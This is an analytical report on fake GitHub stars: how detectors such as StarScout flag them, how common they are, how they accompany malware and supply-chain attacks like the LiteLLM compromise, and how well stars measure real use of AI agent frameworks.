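Fake comments can also hide bad news about a legitimately popular project. On March 24, 2026, a researcher opened an issue (a public problem report) on the GitHub page of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting software to language models. The researcher warned that a hijacked version of the package was stealing passwords. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, which reconstructs the events from GitHub's records, the attacker closed the issue after 61 minutes from a maintainer's stolen account, and a flood of comments followed.

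Boost Security retrieved all 334 comments and found that 293 repeated one of eight phrases, such as "Thanks, that helped!" and "This solved my issue, thank you!" These comments buried the useful replies and could make a hurried reader think someone had already fixed the problem.

The comments came from 123 accounts, 42% of which were at least six years old. Many had real names, professional biographies and projects of their own. Boost Security believes the accounts belonged to real developers whose login details the attacker had stolen. It also found that 89 of the accounts had flooded a discussion about an earlier attack on the security scanner Trivy. A system that gives more weight to accounts with a long history, as Product Hunt's does, could easily count such accounts more than a genuine newcomer's.

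Despite the flood of comments, the warning reached Hacker News in a *Tell HN* thread, where a LiteLLM maintainer wrote that PyPI had blocked all downloads of the package. Nobody has measured whether the comments delayed anyone's response.

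## How are fake stars detected, and how many are there?

A bought star looks like any other on a project's page, so researchers have to judge stars by the behavior of the accounts that gave them. Du and colleagues bought stars as a test and trained a program on the accounts that supplied them. The program identified 63,872 more suspected accounts from 2015 to 2019. Such a program can be accurate only while sellers keep behaving as they did when the researchers bought from them.

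StarScout, a tool by He and colleagues, is designed to work without such examples. It searches GHArchive, a public log of GitHub activity, for patterns that sellers can hardly avoid leaving. The log contains 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It records events as they happen, so it still shows who starred a repository that GitHub has since deleted, but not what the repository contained.

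### Throwaway accounts and reused accounts

StarScout has one test for throwaway accounts and another for accounts that sellers reuse.

StarScout first checks for the low-activity signature, which means that an account's only logged activity is starring one repository and at most one other action, such as forking that repository on the same day. Many real people also sign up, star a friend's project and never come back, so StarScout counts these stars only if a repository has at least 50 of them. The threshold is 50 because that is often the smallest order sellers accept.

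The test for reused accounts is the lockstep signature, which looks for groups of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. Take a group of accounts U and a group of repositories R. Together they have the lockstep signature if:

- |U| ≥ n and |R| ≥ m;
- for every repository r in R, there is a start time t_r and a subset U_r of the accounts, with |U_r| ≥ ρn, such that every account in U_r starred r between t_r and t_r + Δt.

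He and colleagues set n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, so the group must contain at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have stars from at least 25 of the accounts within some 30-day window. The window and the 25 accounts can differ from one repository to the next.

For a smaller example that can be checked by hand, suppose the rule requires only four accounts and three repositories, with the same 50% threshold and 30-day window. Each repository then needs stars from two of the four accounts within 30 days.

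| Account | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2 | April 5 | none |
| B | March 9 | none | May 10 |
| C | none | April 20 | June 28 |
| D | June 30 | none | May 14 |

X qualifies because A and B starred it a week apart, and D's late star does not disqualify it. Y qualifies through A and C, and Z through B and D. The group therefore has the signature, although no account starred all three repositories. If C had starred Y on June 20 instead, no 30-day window would contain two of Y's stars. Only two repositories would then qualify, so the group would not have the signature.

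A site with tens of millions of users has too many combinations of 50 accounts and 10 repositories to check them all, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm Facebook has used to find fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository and a trial time window, and looks for the largest group of accounts that starred that repository and others at around the same times. It then adjusts the window to look for a larger group, and repeats until the group stops improving. If the final group is big enough, StarScout keeps it, and the search moves on to another starting point. This method is fast, but it can miss groups because it only improves on what it has already found.

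### From six million stars to 3.81 million

The two tests flagged about six million stars in 26,254 repositories, 4.93 million for the lockstep signature and 1.06 million for the low-activity signature. Many of the flagged repositories were famous projects with a small proportion of suspicious stars. He and colleagues infer that fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal, so having some fake stars doesn't mean a project's owner wanted them.

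A further filter is meant to remove these bystanders. It keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes must also exceed 10% of the repository's total stars. A project with 300 stars would pass if 80 were suspect and 60 of those came in a month with 90 new stars. A project with 40,000 stars, 2,000 of them suspect, would fail because the suspect share is only 5%.

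The filter left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or about 205 suspected fake stars per repository and 13 per account. He and colleagues call the activity at these repositories "fake star campaigns", and most of their findings concern this smaller set.

Press reports have mixed up the counts from before and after filtering. Saxena reports six million stars across 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts, but the star count is from before filtering and the other two are from after it. Other totals come from an earlier draft with less data, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024). The heise online article *3.1 million malicious fake stars discovered on GitHub* appears to use that draft's count after filtering. The increase from 3.1 million to six million is therefore mostly due to a change in what the reports counted.

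### How accurate are the flags?

To find out how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues tested it on a list of accounts and repositories from the Stargazers Ghost Network, a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. They chose not to buy fake stars for the test because that would have paid the sellers and created spam. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories on the list (81%) and 11,903 of the 15,672 accounts (76%).

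These are good results for a program that had no examples to learn from, but they come from a single criminal network. The list also included only repositories with more than 50 stars, so the test couldn't measure how many smaller purchases StarScout misses. It must miss many, because its filter requires more than 50 stars in a month, which excludes a project that bought a single batch of 50.

StarScout's false positives are harder to count, because nobody outside GitHub can look up whether a star was bought. He et al. instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. They compared the results with those for random samples of 10,000 repositories that had at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred them.

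| Share no longer on GitHub | Flagged, before filtering | Flagged, after filtering | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 70.05% | 90.42% | 5.03% |
| Accounts | 18.77% | 57.07% | 3.54% |

The filter made the most difference to repositories flagged for low-activity accounts. Only 14% of all the repositories flagged this way had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that passed the filter. Stars from many one-time accounts are weak evidence of fakery on their own, since any project that attracts newcomers to GitHub will have them.

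The deletions put a rough limit on the detector's errors, though Saxena writes that they proved it accurate. Even if GitHub deleted every correctly flagged repository, and deleted wrongly flagged ones at the ordinary rate of 5%, about 90% of the flags would have to be right to produce the observed deletion rate. The same calculation for accounts gives about 55%.

But wrongly flagged repositories may well disappear more often than ordinary ones. GitHub removes malware and pirated software however they got their stars, so a mistaken flag on a malware repository would look correct once the repository was removed. Staying online doesn't prove that a project's stars were real, either. He and colleagues found a supposed game cheat that was still online after almost all of its 149 suspected fake stars had gone.

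The deletions also don't show whether the 1,783 flagged repositories that were still online had been flagged correctly. If StarScout had flagged every one by mistake, the calculation above would come out the same. Even a detector that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories, as He and colleagues point out. If all of those were still online, they would make up about a tenth of the 1,783. The deletion rate is therefore much better evidence for the claim that fake stars promote a great deal of malware than for an accusation against a working AI tool.

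### How common are fake stars?

Fake star campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, He and colleagues found campaigns at 3,499 repositories, or 16.66% of those that gained at least 50 stars that month. The share of active accounts taking part peaked in March 2024 at 6.59%, about 117,000 accounts. The log keeps records of deleted repositories, so the surge can't simply be the result of GitHub having had more time to delete older ones.

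Saxena applies the 16.66% figure to all repositories with 50 or more stars, but the researchers counted only the roughly 21,000 that gained at least 50 in July. An unknown project could enter the count by buying 60 stars that month, while a project with thousands of stars was left out if it gained few new ones, so the figure doesn't mean that one in six established projects cheats.

Fake stars are a much smaller part of GitHub as a whole. He and colleagues put them at no more than 1% of all stars in any month. Their totals give a slightly higher share, about 1.2% (3.81 million of 326 million). The earlier draft counted 610 million stars in the log, which would bring the share below 1%. Established projects receive most of the stars on GitHub, and fake star campaigns are concentrated in small repositories.

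About 84% of these repositories were active for less than ten days. In the names of the deleted ones, "bot" appeared 1,071 times, "free" 856 times and "crack" 721 times, alongside names of Adobe products and video games. He et al. infer from similar repositories still online that most of the deleted ones were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. They couldn't check the code because the log doesn't store it.

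Only 229 of the repositories with fake star campaigns were linked to packages in a registry, where developers look for serious tools. These repositories had 738 packages between them, and about 70% of the packages had no other package depending on them. The number of packages with fake stars is probably higher, because some packages don't link to their source code on GitHub. The security company Socket, which worked on the study, used the results to warn its customers. Its alert appeared for 283 of about two million lists of software components.

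Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories, or 0.42%, had appeared on GitHub's trending page. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the page's ranking filters out most projects with only superficial popularity. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending*, published on November 30, 2026, is more alarming, describing fake repositories that borrow the names of real AI tools and use bought stars to reach GitHub's popular lists. On the day of publication, InsiderLLM's news monitor flagged nine such repositories as trending. They posed as Windows versions of tools such as Qwen and Langflow, and sent visitors to another site for a command or a locked file.

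The two accounts can both be true. Nine successes in a day would be alarming for users even if thousands of other attempts had failed, and a monitor can call a project trending when GitHub's page hasn't listed it. But the figure of 78 is weak evidence that GitHub's ranking works. The archive that He and colleagues used covered trending projects in only five programming languages, so they expect the true number to be higher. Most of the campaigns were also too small and short to compete for 25 places, with or without a filter. A fair test would compare projects that gained a given number of real stars in a day with projects that gained the same number of fake ones, and see which reached the page.

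### AI projects among the survivors

He and colleagues read the documentation of surviving repositories to find out what they were for. They checked every one that had reached the trending page or had links to packages, plus a random sample of the rest. One researcher sorted them by purpose, with OpenAI's o3-mini model as a second opinion.

| Group | Repositories read | AI and language models | Spam or phishing |
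|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the trending page | 78 | 25 (32.1%) | 16 (20.5%) |
| Linked to packages | 229 | 36 (15.7%) | 22 (9.6%) |
| Random sample of the rest | 299 | 45 (15.1%) | 93 (31.1%) |
| All, counting each once | 580 | 96 (16.6%) | 131 (22.6%) |

AI was the largest category after spam and phishing overall, but among repositories with packages, blockchain projects and web frameworks were both more common than AI. The overall AI share of 16.6% overweights trending projects, because the researchers read all of those and only a fifth of the rest. Scaling up the random sample gives about 270 AI repositories among the 1,783 surviving repositories, or 15%.

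That is a share of the flagged projects, so it doesn't show what share of AI projects buy stars. For that, we would need to know how many AI repositories gained stars over the same period, and a great many did in 2024. We also can't learn much about agent tools from this category, because it mixes startups' products with code that accompanies academic papers. It leaves out AI tutorials and lists of AI tools, which the researchers counted elsewhere.

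The figures also don't show who paid for the stars. Some projects may have had no fake stars, and this is more likely for AI projects than for those in most other fields.

### When real enthusiasm looks fake

Genuine users can also produce the patterns used to detect fake stars. If 50 developers read an AI newsletter that recommends ten new projects over a few months, and about half of them star each project within 30 days of reading about it, the group fits the definition of lockstep exactly, even though nobody was paid. Regular visitors to GitHub's trending page could produce the same pattern. A viral project also attracts people who open an account just to star it, which matches the low-activity signature.

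StarScout's filter removes many such cases, but its raw flags can mislead when they are treated as proof of fraud. In *Fake GitHub Stars*, heathdutton describes an unofficial run of StarScout on data for January 2025, the month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and became world news. The run flagged more than 600,000 stars on DeepSeek's repositories and more than 117,000 on Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. The author accepts that some of this may be ordinary viral growth, but still concludes that AI and blockchain are the most fraudulent sectors on GitHub.

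Some of the list's counts of suspicious stars can't be right. For open-r1, an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's new model, the list shows 121,231 suspicious stars but only 12,739 stars gained in January. The project was only days old at the end of January, so it can't have gained the rest earlier. The run probably counted a star again each time the account that gave it appeared in another group.

This matters because at least one of the list's figures has spread. index.vn's *six million fake github stars fuel startup funding fraud study finds* also gives the 47.4% that Saxena reports for the blockchain project at the top of Runa Capital's ranking, but presents it as StarScout's estimate. In their StarScout paper, He and colleagues don't give this figure, and they avoid naming projects unless they are obviously malicious. According to the software's readme, hehao98's *StarScout*, any single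 entry in the data may be a false alarm, and people should not use the data to shame projects.

Simpler checks have the same problem. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of frameworks for building teams of agents, flags stars using signs such as a new account, an empty profile or an hour in which a project gained at least 50 stars. For OpenAI's Agents SDK, the flagged stars cluster around the launch, and the study treats them as a likely effect of the publicity. A launch by a well-known AI company could easily bring 50 real stars in an hour, but the same burst would be much more suspicious for an unknown project.

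### Measurements since 2024

StarScout's published data end in December 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the whole of GitHub since then. Cost is unlikely to be the reason. According to the readme file, the searches read at least 60 terabytes of data at $6.25 per terabyte, or about $375, and the lockstep search takes about a week.

The newest detector, from *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), looks for eight kinds of abuse on GitHub, including fake stars, misleading keywords and invented contributors. It uses StarScout unchanged to find the fake stars. All its accuracy measures were above 89%, but Cheng, Ma and colleagues tested it on 392 examples, or about 49 for each kind of abuse if they divided them evenly. They also took examples from earlier studies and security reports, which tend to describe the clearest cases. The result adds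 little to what He and colleagues had already shown.

Reports of individual campaigns show that the trade has continued. On December 1, 2026, the security company JFrog described a network that advertised game cheats on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. At least one of the supposed cheats installed a program that steals passwords. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), published by The Hacker News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum, puts the number of GitHub repositories in the network at 1,559.

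According to *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026), the attackers had prepared 1,557 GitHub accounts, which gave each other's repositories about 340,000 stars. That averages 218 stars per repository, close to the 205 in StarScout's data. The total is about 9% of the stars StarScout attributed to campaigns over five and a half years. The attackers uploaded the latest batch of repositories in 11 hours, after GitHub had deleted about 500 from an earlier batch.

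One huge campaign shows that a single operator can change the totals, but not whether fake stars overall have become more common since 2024. If a future count found a sharp one-month rise, it would be worth checking how much of it came from one network before concluding that more projects were cheating.

### Older accounts and hidden names

More expensive accounts are harder to detect. An account with years of varied activity can't have the low-activity signature. StarScout can still catch it through the lockstep signature if the seller reuses it often enough. Many of the accounts StarScout caught this way had been active for about as long as ordinary users who star projects. About 15% of accounts in campaigns also uploaded code and created repositories, and He and colleagues couldn't always tell from the profiles whether a real person was behind them.

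By January 2025, 72% of the low-activity accounts in campaigns had disappeared, compared with 49% of the lockstep accounts. GitHub may find these older accounts harder to identify, or StarScout may be wrong about more of them. The deletion figures are consistent with both explanations.

Sellers seem to have no trouble getting accounts. IBM's *3,000 “ghost accounts” on GitHub spreading malware* reports that the Stargazers Ghost Network charged $2 for a trusted account with an aged repository, about the same price that Du and colleagues report for a used account. Saxena reports that the more expensive services combine aged accounts with gradual delivery. Gradual delivery makes detection even harder, since both the lockstep test and the filter depend on many stars arriving close together. Similar sellers of Facebook likes evaded detectors by imitating ordinary users, according to research that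 He and colleagues cite.

StarScout's count is therefore probably most complete for cheap, hurried campaigns. Malware campaigns are often like this because their repositories survive for only a few days. A startup that wants its stars to last until it meets investors has more reason to pay for good accounts and take its time. This difference may partly explain why malware is so common in the data, and there could be more legitimate-looking projects with bought stars than StarScout suggests. Nobody has tested StarScout on a large set of expensive stars, so it is unknown how many it misses.

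Outsiders checking a project for fake stars also have less information than they did in 2024. Until mid-2026, anyone could list the accounts that had starred a repository and look at their profiles. On June 30, GitHub announced in *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see that list. GitHub said spammers were using the lists to collect people's details.

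In September, after pressure from people whose tools had stopped working, GitHub added a substitute that gives the number of new stars over time but no names (GitHub, *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data*, 2026). Tianzhou explains in *The New GitHub Star History API* that it provides a count for every day since a repository began. The old list stopped at 40,000 stars, so the new data are more complete for the largest projects. They can show a sudden jump, but not whether the stars came from throwaway accounts or from people who had just read about the project in the news.

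Large-scale detection may still be possible after the change, because StarScout uses the log of public events rather than the lists on repository pages. According to GitHub's documentation for the March 2026 version of its API, the public event feed names the account behind each star, and the June announcement doesn't include that feed among its restrictions. If GitHub ever removes the names from the feed too, neither of StarScout's signatures will work on new data, and only GitHub will be able to run this kind of test.

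## How far do star counts reflect real use of AI agent frameworks?

A framework can have no fake stars and still have few users, because starring a project takes one click and building something with it can take weeks. MetaGPT, whose agents play the roles of staff at a software company, had 67,500 stars in April 2026, the second-highest count among the 51 Python agent frameworks that *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) surveyed. Yet PyPI recorded only about 42,000 downloads of MetaGPT a month. Anthropic's kit for building on its models had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million monthly downloads. Many of those downloads probably came from companies' build servers, but a company whose servers keep downloading the kit is presumably using it.

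Stars still give some indication of use. *The Fault in Our Stars* (Koch, Klein and Johns, 2024) compared stars with downloads for 925,978 web packages. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, the correlation was 0.47 for PHP, 0.33 for Ruby and 0.14 for JavaScript. The study also checked the front pages of about 70,000 popular websites for 58 JavaScript libraries. The number of sites using a library had a correlation of 0.61 with its stars and 0.63 with its downloads, so stars were almost as good a guide as downloads. But 58 libraries is a small sample, and they run in a visitor's browser, where researchers can see them, so the same method can't count agent frameworks on private servers.

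### Who stars, who contributes and who comes back

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, by Zhang and colleagues at Cisco and Indiana University, provides the most detailed data on agent frameworks. It tracks 15 frameworks from late 2022 to March 2026, using data on 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), 86,241 commits and 987,330 user profiles.

The study treats stars as a measure of awareness only. It measures adoption by the number of contributors per 1,000 stars, counting anyone who wrote a commit or pull request except accounts with bot-like names. It measures retention by how many of the people who first contributed during a framework's first 180 days contributed again within the following year.

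| Framework | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |
| LangChain | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| Google ADK | 18,460 | 621 | 33.6 |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 1,716 | 9.4 |
| Langflow | 146,655 | 707 | 4.8 |
| MetaGPT | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that star counts are unreliable. AutoGPT, an early agent that seemed to complete whole tasks by itself, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 after demonstrations spread on social media. It now has the most stars of the 15 but fewer than a quarter as many contributors per star as LangChain. One viral month can lower this ratio for years. Without the stars from that April, AutoGPT would have about 24 contributors per 1,000 stars, slightly more than LangGraph, although some of its contributors presumably joined because of the publicity.

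They also found that attention and contribution often go to different projects. Langflow and MetaGPT have many stars and few contributors, while Pydantic AI has the reverse. LangChain has plenty of both, partly because other frameworks build on it. Only 590 people contributed to frameworks from more than one organization, and 82.5% of them had worked on LangChain. Comparing stars with contributors may be unfair to Langflow, which lets people assemble agents on screen with little code, because someone who chose it to avoid programming is unlikely to send in a code change.

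The study also reports that retention drops most steeply in the first 30 days, but this is partly a result of how it measures retention. Every contributor counts as retained on day 0, so each curve starts at 100%. After that, the curve shows the share who have returned at least once, which can only rise. A more useful result is that few contributors return for the first time after day 90. Fewer than 35% of AutoGPT's early contributors returned within a year, compared with about 45% of LangChain's. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and Agent Framework did best, at 68% and 69%, but 42% and 58% of their early contributors appeared to work for Microsoft, so some may have returned because it was their job.

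### Inattention or faking?

All of this could happen without fake stars. To look for them, Zhang and colleagues flagged each star that had at least two of three warning signs: the account was new, its profile was empty, and the star was given during an unusually busy hour. Langflow had the highest share of flagged stars, at 27.7%, followed by AutoGPT at 16.8% and OpenAI's Agents SDK at 5.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe these stars as anomalous and don't claim that anyone bought them.

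About 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived in busy hours, and 28% came from accounts with empty profiles. If the two signs were unrelated, about 17% of the stars would have both (0.61 × 0.28), which is close to the share actually flagged. The flags therefore add little to the known fact that AutoGPT went viral.

Langflow's stars are harder to explain. About 27% came from accounts no more than a week old, compared with under 3% for AutoGPT. But new accounts usually have empty profiles, so a real person who joins GitHub to star Langflow will often show two suspicious signs at once. A tool for people who don't program may attract many such newcomers. Another possible explanation given in the study is publicity around IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company. Accounts used to sell stars may also have starred Langflow to look genuine, as He and colleagues believe such accounts do with well-known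 projects. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It is good evidence that many people star frameworks they never work on, but not that any of the 15 projects paid for stars.

### Quick checks and their errors

Outsiders often use simpler checks. Two of these are the ratio of forks to stars and the ratio of watchers to stars, on the theory that real users are more likely to copy the code or follow its updates. Outsiders also examine the accounts that gave the stars. Accounts with no followers or public repositories look suspicious, as does a large group of accounts opened within the same few weeks. Another common check is for a burst of stars at a project where nobody is committing code.

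The table shows the results of some of these checks for LangChain, AutoGPT and Flask, a web framework widely used since 2010. Flask's star and fork counts come from ecosyste.ms in March 2026. LangChain's come from Star History's *langchain-ai/langchain* for October, and AutoGPT's from Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* for April. The other rows come from an April 2026 investigation by the website Awesome Agents, which Saxena reposted.

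| | Flask | LangChain | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 71,378 | 148,100 | 183,400 |
| Forks | 16,747 | 24,900 | 46,200 |
| Forks per 1,000 stars | 235 | 168 | 252 |
| Watchers per 1,000 stars | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Stargazers with no followers | 10.0% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Stargazers with no public repositories | 5.3% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Median age of stargazers' accounts | 13 years | 8 years | 11 years |

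Awesome Agents recommends a closer look at any project with more than 10,000 stars and fewer than 50 forks per 1,000 stars. All three projects are well above that ratio. The investigation reports only 90 forks per 1,000 stars for AutoGPT, which would mean about 16,500 forks, but Star History shows 46,200.

AutoGPT has the highest fork ratio of the three, even though most of its early contributors never came back. People caught up in a craze fork projects as well as star them. The ratio also failed to separate heavily used frameworks from little-used ones in data that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected up to July 2025 for *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*. MetaGPT had about 120 forks per 1,000 stars and LangChain about 165, but GitHub listed only 119 repositories that depended on MetaGPT, compared with 272,000 for LangChain.

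Watcher ratios can understate real use. LangChain's is a fifth of Flask's, although LangChain has a huge number of users. One reason may be that watching a busy repository fills a user's inbox with notifications.

In *We Scanned 100 AI Repos on GitHub. Here's What We Found*, TrustStar, which offers a tool that scores repositories, calls star growth without activity the clearest sign of inflation. That check would cast suspicion on Flask, which gained 187 stars in a week in November 2026 while its developers uploaded no changes, according to Star History's *pallets/flask*. In April, AutoGPT had gained 48 stars in a week with 328 uploads. A mature library may need no changes for weeks, so the check works better for a new project that suddenly becomes popular.

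Profiles can look odd for innocent reasons too. Suppose 300 students in a university course have to open GitHub accounts, then star and fork an agent framework for homework. The framework gains 300 stars from accounts with no followers, all opened in the same week, and its fork ratio goes up. A consumer app that becomes popular with people who don't program would also attract stars from empty accounts, but few forks. Account age depends partly on the age of the project, since people who starred Flask in 2012 must have accounts at least that old.

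### The project at the top of an investor ranking

Awesome Agents examined 20 repositories and aimed to sample 150 stargazers from each. It chose projects flagged by StarScout, fast-growing AI projects from Runa Capital's ranking, and well-known projects that it expected to look normal. Because it chose many of the projects for being suspicious, the results can't show how common fake stars are.

The investigation gives no margin of error. With 150 profiles drawn at random, a percentage could be off by up to 8 points at the 95% confidence level. Some samples must have been a different size. The 5.9% for LangChain can't come from 150 profiles, because eight profiles would be 5.3% and nine would be 6.0%. The figures for LangChain and AutoGPT would both fit samples of 51, for which the margin is up to 14 points.

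Awesome Agents may have missed more recent stargazers, which would be a bigger problem. GitHub's ordinary list of stargazers started with the oldest stars and stopped at 40,000. If Awesome Agents used that list, it saw none of the people who starred Langflow as it grew from about 49,000 stars to 146,000. This could explain why its Langflow sample looked healthy, with a median account age of almost eight years, while Zhang and colleagues found so many new accounts.

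The investigation's most serious claim is that nearly half the stars of the blockchain project that led Runa's ranking for the second quarter of 2025 may be artificial. It cites the 47.4% figure for suspected fakes. Of the project's stargazers that the investigation sampled, 52% had no followers and 33% had no public repositories. Both shares are far above Flask's, and chance alone can't explain the difference.

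The dates don't support that conclusion. Runa Capital's *Top trending open-source startups in Q2 2025* shows the project with 54,200 stars after 54.2-fold growth, so it had about 1,000 when the quarter began in April. Neither StarScout's published data nor the unofficial list for January 2025 can include the roughly 53,000 stars that took the project to first place. The investigation also gives the project's total in the Q2 ranking as 74,300 stars, but this is the year-end figure from Runa Capital's *Top trending open-source startups in 2025*.

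The quick checks also give conflicting results for the project. It has 52 forks per 1,000 stars, just above the investigation's threshold, and 22 watchers per 1,000 stars, almost four times LangChain's figure. Awesome Agents considers the numbers of six projects signs of manipulation, but only two of those projects fall below the fork threshold.

The unusual profiles might come from bought stars, from a reward campaign, or from cryptocurrency enthusiasts who have no code to publish. TrustStar describes a different cryptocurrency project whose website offered points for every star. Its repositories gained about 11,000 stars each within 48 hours, apparently from real people who wanted the tokens. Profiles alone wouldn't show whether a project had paid a seller or run a giveaway like this one. The investigation includes no reply from any project it names and doesn't state whether the projects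 were asked for comment. Its numbers are reason to question the top-ranked project, but not enough to accuse it of buying stars.

Runa Capital's ranking would be easy to manipulate. The firm says it ranks by growth in stars because a single public number is simple and lets outsiders verify the results. Its investment team checks by hand that each entry belongs to a startup, but it mentions no check for fake stars in its published method.

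### Measures that are harder to fake

The number of projects that depend on a framework is better evidence of use than its star count, because someone has to write software that requires the framework. Anyone can also inspect those projects to judge whether they are real. Among 1,575 agent projects on GitHub, Wang and colleagues found LangChain in 105, LangGraph in 26 and MetaGPT in two, although MetaGPT had almost three times as many stars as LangGraph.

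GitHub's counts of dependent projects can be badly incomplete for new frameworks. Huang and colleagues found no count for Google's ADK, but a search of public requirement files turned up about 4,900 mentions of it. Neither method covers companies' private code. Dependents can also be fake. According to *how to ruin all of package management* (2025), a maintainer can split one library into ten packages that inflate each other's dependent counts, and similar incentives have already led to 150,000 spam packages. It therefore helps to count the distinct owners of the dependent projects and to read a few of the projects.

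Returning contributors are harder to fake than stars because a convincing fake takes months of plausible changes, although AI-written code has made this easier. A count of returning contributors also misses everyone who uses a framework without contributing changes back, including companies that keep their changes in a private copy. A company can raise the count without faking anything by assigning its own staff to the project, so the number of returning outside contributors is more informative than the total.

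Installation counts cover private users that the other two measures miss. But they are the easiest of the three to fake, even after researchers leave out known mirrors and bots. Even when nobody fakes them, they can understate use, since a company that installs a framework once and copies it to a thousand machines may appear as one download.

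## Do faked numbers change what developers install?

A faked count can mislead people only if they consider it when choosing software, and most developers say they do. But when researchers slightly raised the counts of randomly chosen Python packages, they found no sign that anyone responded. People who inflated the counts of ClawHub skills by much larger amounts soon had strangers running their code.

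### What developers say

*What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) reports a March 2017 survey that asked GitHub users whether they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Of the 777 who answered, 73% said yes. About a quarter of those who said yes volunteered that stars influenced them strongly, and the true share may be higher because another third didn't elaborate. Others weighed stars along with recent activity, documentation or the license. One wanted to see "at least a couple of stars", and another noticed only whether a project had hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands.

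The sample probably leans toward people who care about stars, since everyone in it had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects. But a survey that recruited people differently had similar results. In *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?*, Mujahid, Abdalkareem and Shihab (2022) asked 118 npm developers to rate 17 factors from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Documentation had the highest average rating (4.64), followed by downloads (4.30) and stars (3.97). All three scored higher than whether a package depends on software with known vulnerabilities (3.70). Forks, which can also be faked, came last (2.12).

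Mujahid and colleagues also compared 2,527 packages and found that those used by many other packages tended to have more downloads, more stars and longer readme files. This doesn't show that the high numbers led developers to choose those packages, because a package's downloads rise once other developers have built on it.

Popularity looks less important in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries* (Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues, 2020), which combined interviews with a survey. Thirteen interviewees considered a library's popularity, judging it by stars, downloads or the number of projects depending on it, but only 30% of survey respondents called popularity highly influential, while 59% gave it low or moderate influence. More respondents rated maturity and stability (62%), ease of use (55%) and documentation (51%) as highly influential. The npm survey didn't include maturity or ease of use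 among its 17 factors, which may be one reason downloads and stars ranked so close to the top.

Some developers don't make the final decision about what to install. One interviewee said that in financial systems, a security team often has to inspect a new library before anyone can use it. A high star count could put a library on the shortlist there, but the library would still have to pass the inspection.

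Surveys can't measure how much a higher number would change a developer's choice. A developer who considers stars may use them only to rule out projects that have none. Another may ignore the numbers and install the first search result, without knowing that it ranks first because of its download count.

### A few dozen extra stars

Shen and colleagues placed the 50-star orders in May 2023 as part of a randomized experiment. They started with 622 packages newly listed on PyPI in the last week of April that had a public GitHub repository. They chose new packages because developers have little else to judge them by, so stars should matter most.

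The team picked 100 of the packages at random and had 20 people, including the three researchers, star their repositories. It then bought 50 more stars for each of 25 packages chosen at random from the 100. The other 522 packages served as a control group. By May 21, the median repository had gained 20 stars among the 75 packages without bought stars and 69 among the 25 with them, while the control group's median was still zero.

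The researchers then tracked downloads until the end of October, leaving out those by known robots and mirrors. They compared medians because a few very popular packages distorted the averages. The table shows how far each treated group's median was above or below the control group's, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

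| Date in 2023 | Control group's median downloads | Difference with 20 extra stars | Difference with 69 extra stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 20 | 44 | +4 (−13 to +21) | +5 (−42 to +52) |
| August 20 | 65 | +14 (−13 to +41) | −2 (−52 to +48) |
| October 20 | 84 | +13 (−35 to +61) | +10 (−50 to +70) |

Shen and colleagues found no detectable effect, since every interval includes zero. They also found no increase in forks, proposed changes or problem reports, and the added stars didn't attract more stars from other people.

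But the intervals are wide, especially for the 25 packages with bought stars. The June data were compatible with anything from almost no downloads to more than twice the control group's 44. The experiment is good evidence that 69 stars don't make a new package's downloads surge, but it can't rule out that they increase downloads by half or even double them.

The median for packages with bought stars had also fallen from about 70 stars to 22 when the team checked again later, presumably because GitHub had removed the fake accounts. For part of the period, the experiment was therefore comparing packages with about 20 extra stars to packages with no extra stars.

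Another problem is that a star count can influence only people who see it. The median control package had just 84 downloads by late October, and nobody knows how many of the downloaders had looked at the GitHub page first. A developer who installs a package because a colleague recommended it may never see the stars. The researchers also kept star counts too low for any project to reach GitHub's trending page, so the experiment tested whether stars persuade visitors but not whether they attract them.

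The team found no statistically significant evidence of stronger effects among packages that are harder to evaluate, which it judged roughly by repository size and documentation length. Among packages with short documentation, those with bought stars had a median of 29 to 55 more downloads than the control group, depending on the date, but all the intervals included zero. A difference like this would make sense if people rely on stars when they have little to read, but splitting 25 packages in two leaves only about a dozen in each half. Shen and colleagues estimate that a reliable test of such differences would need a sample about 16 times as large as a test of the main effect.

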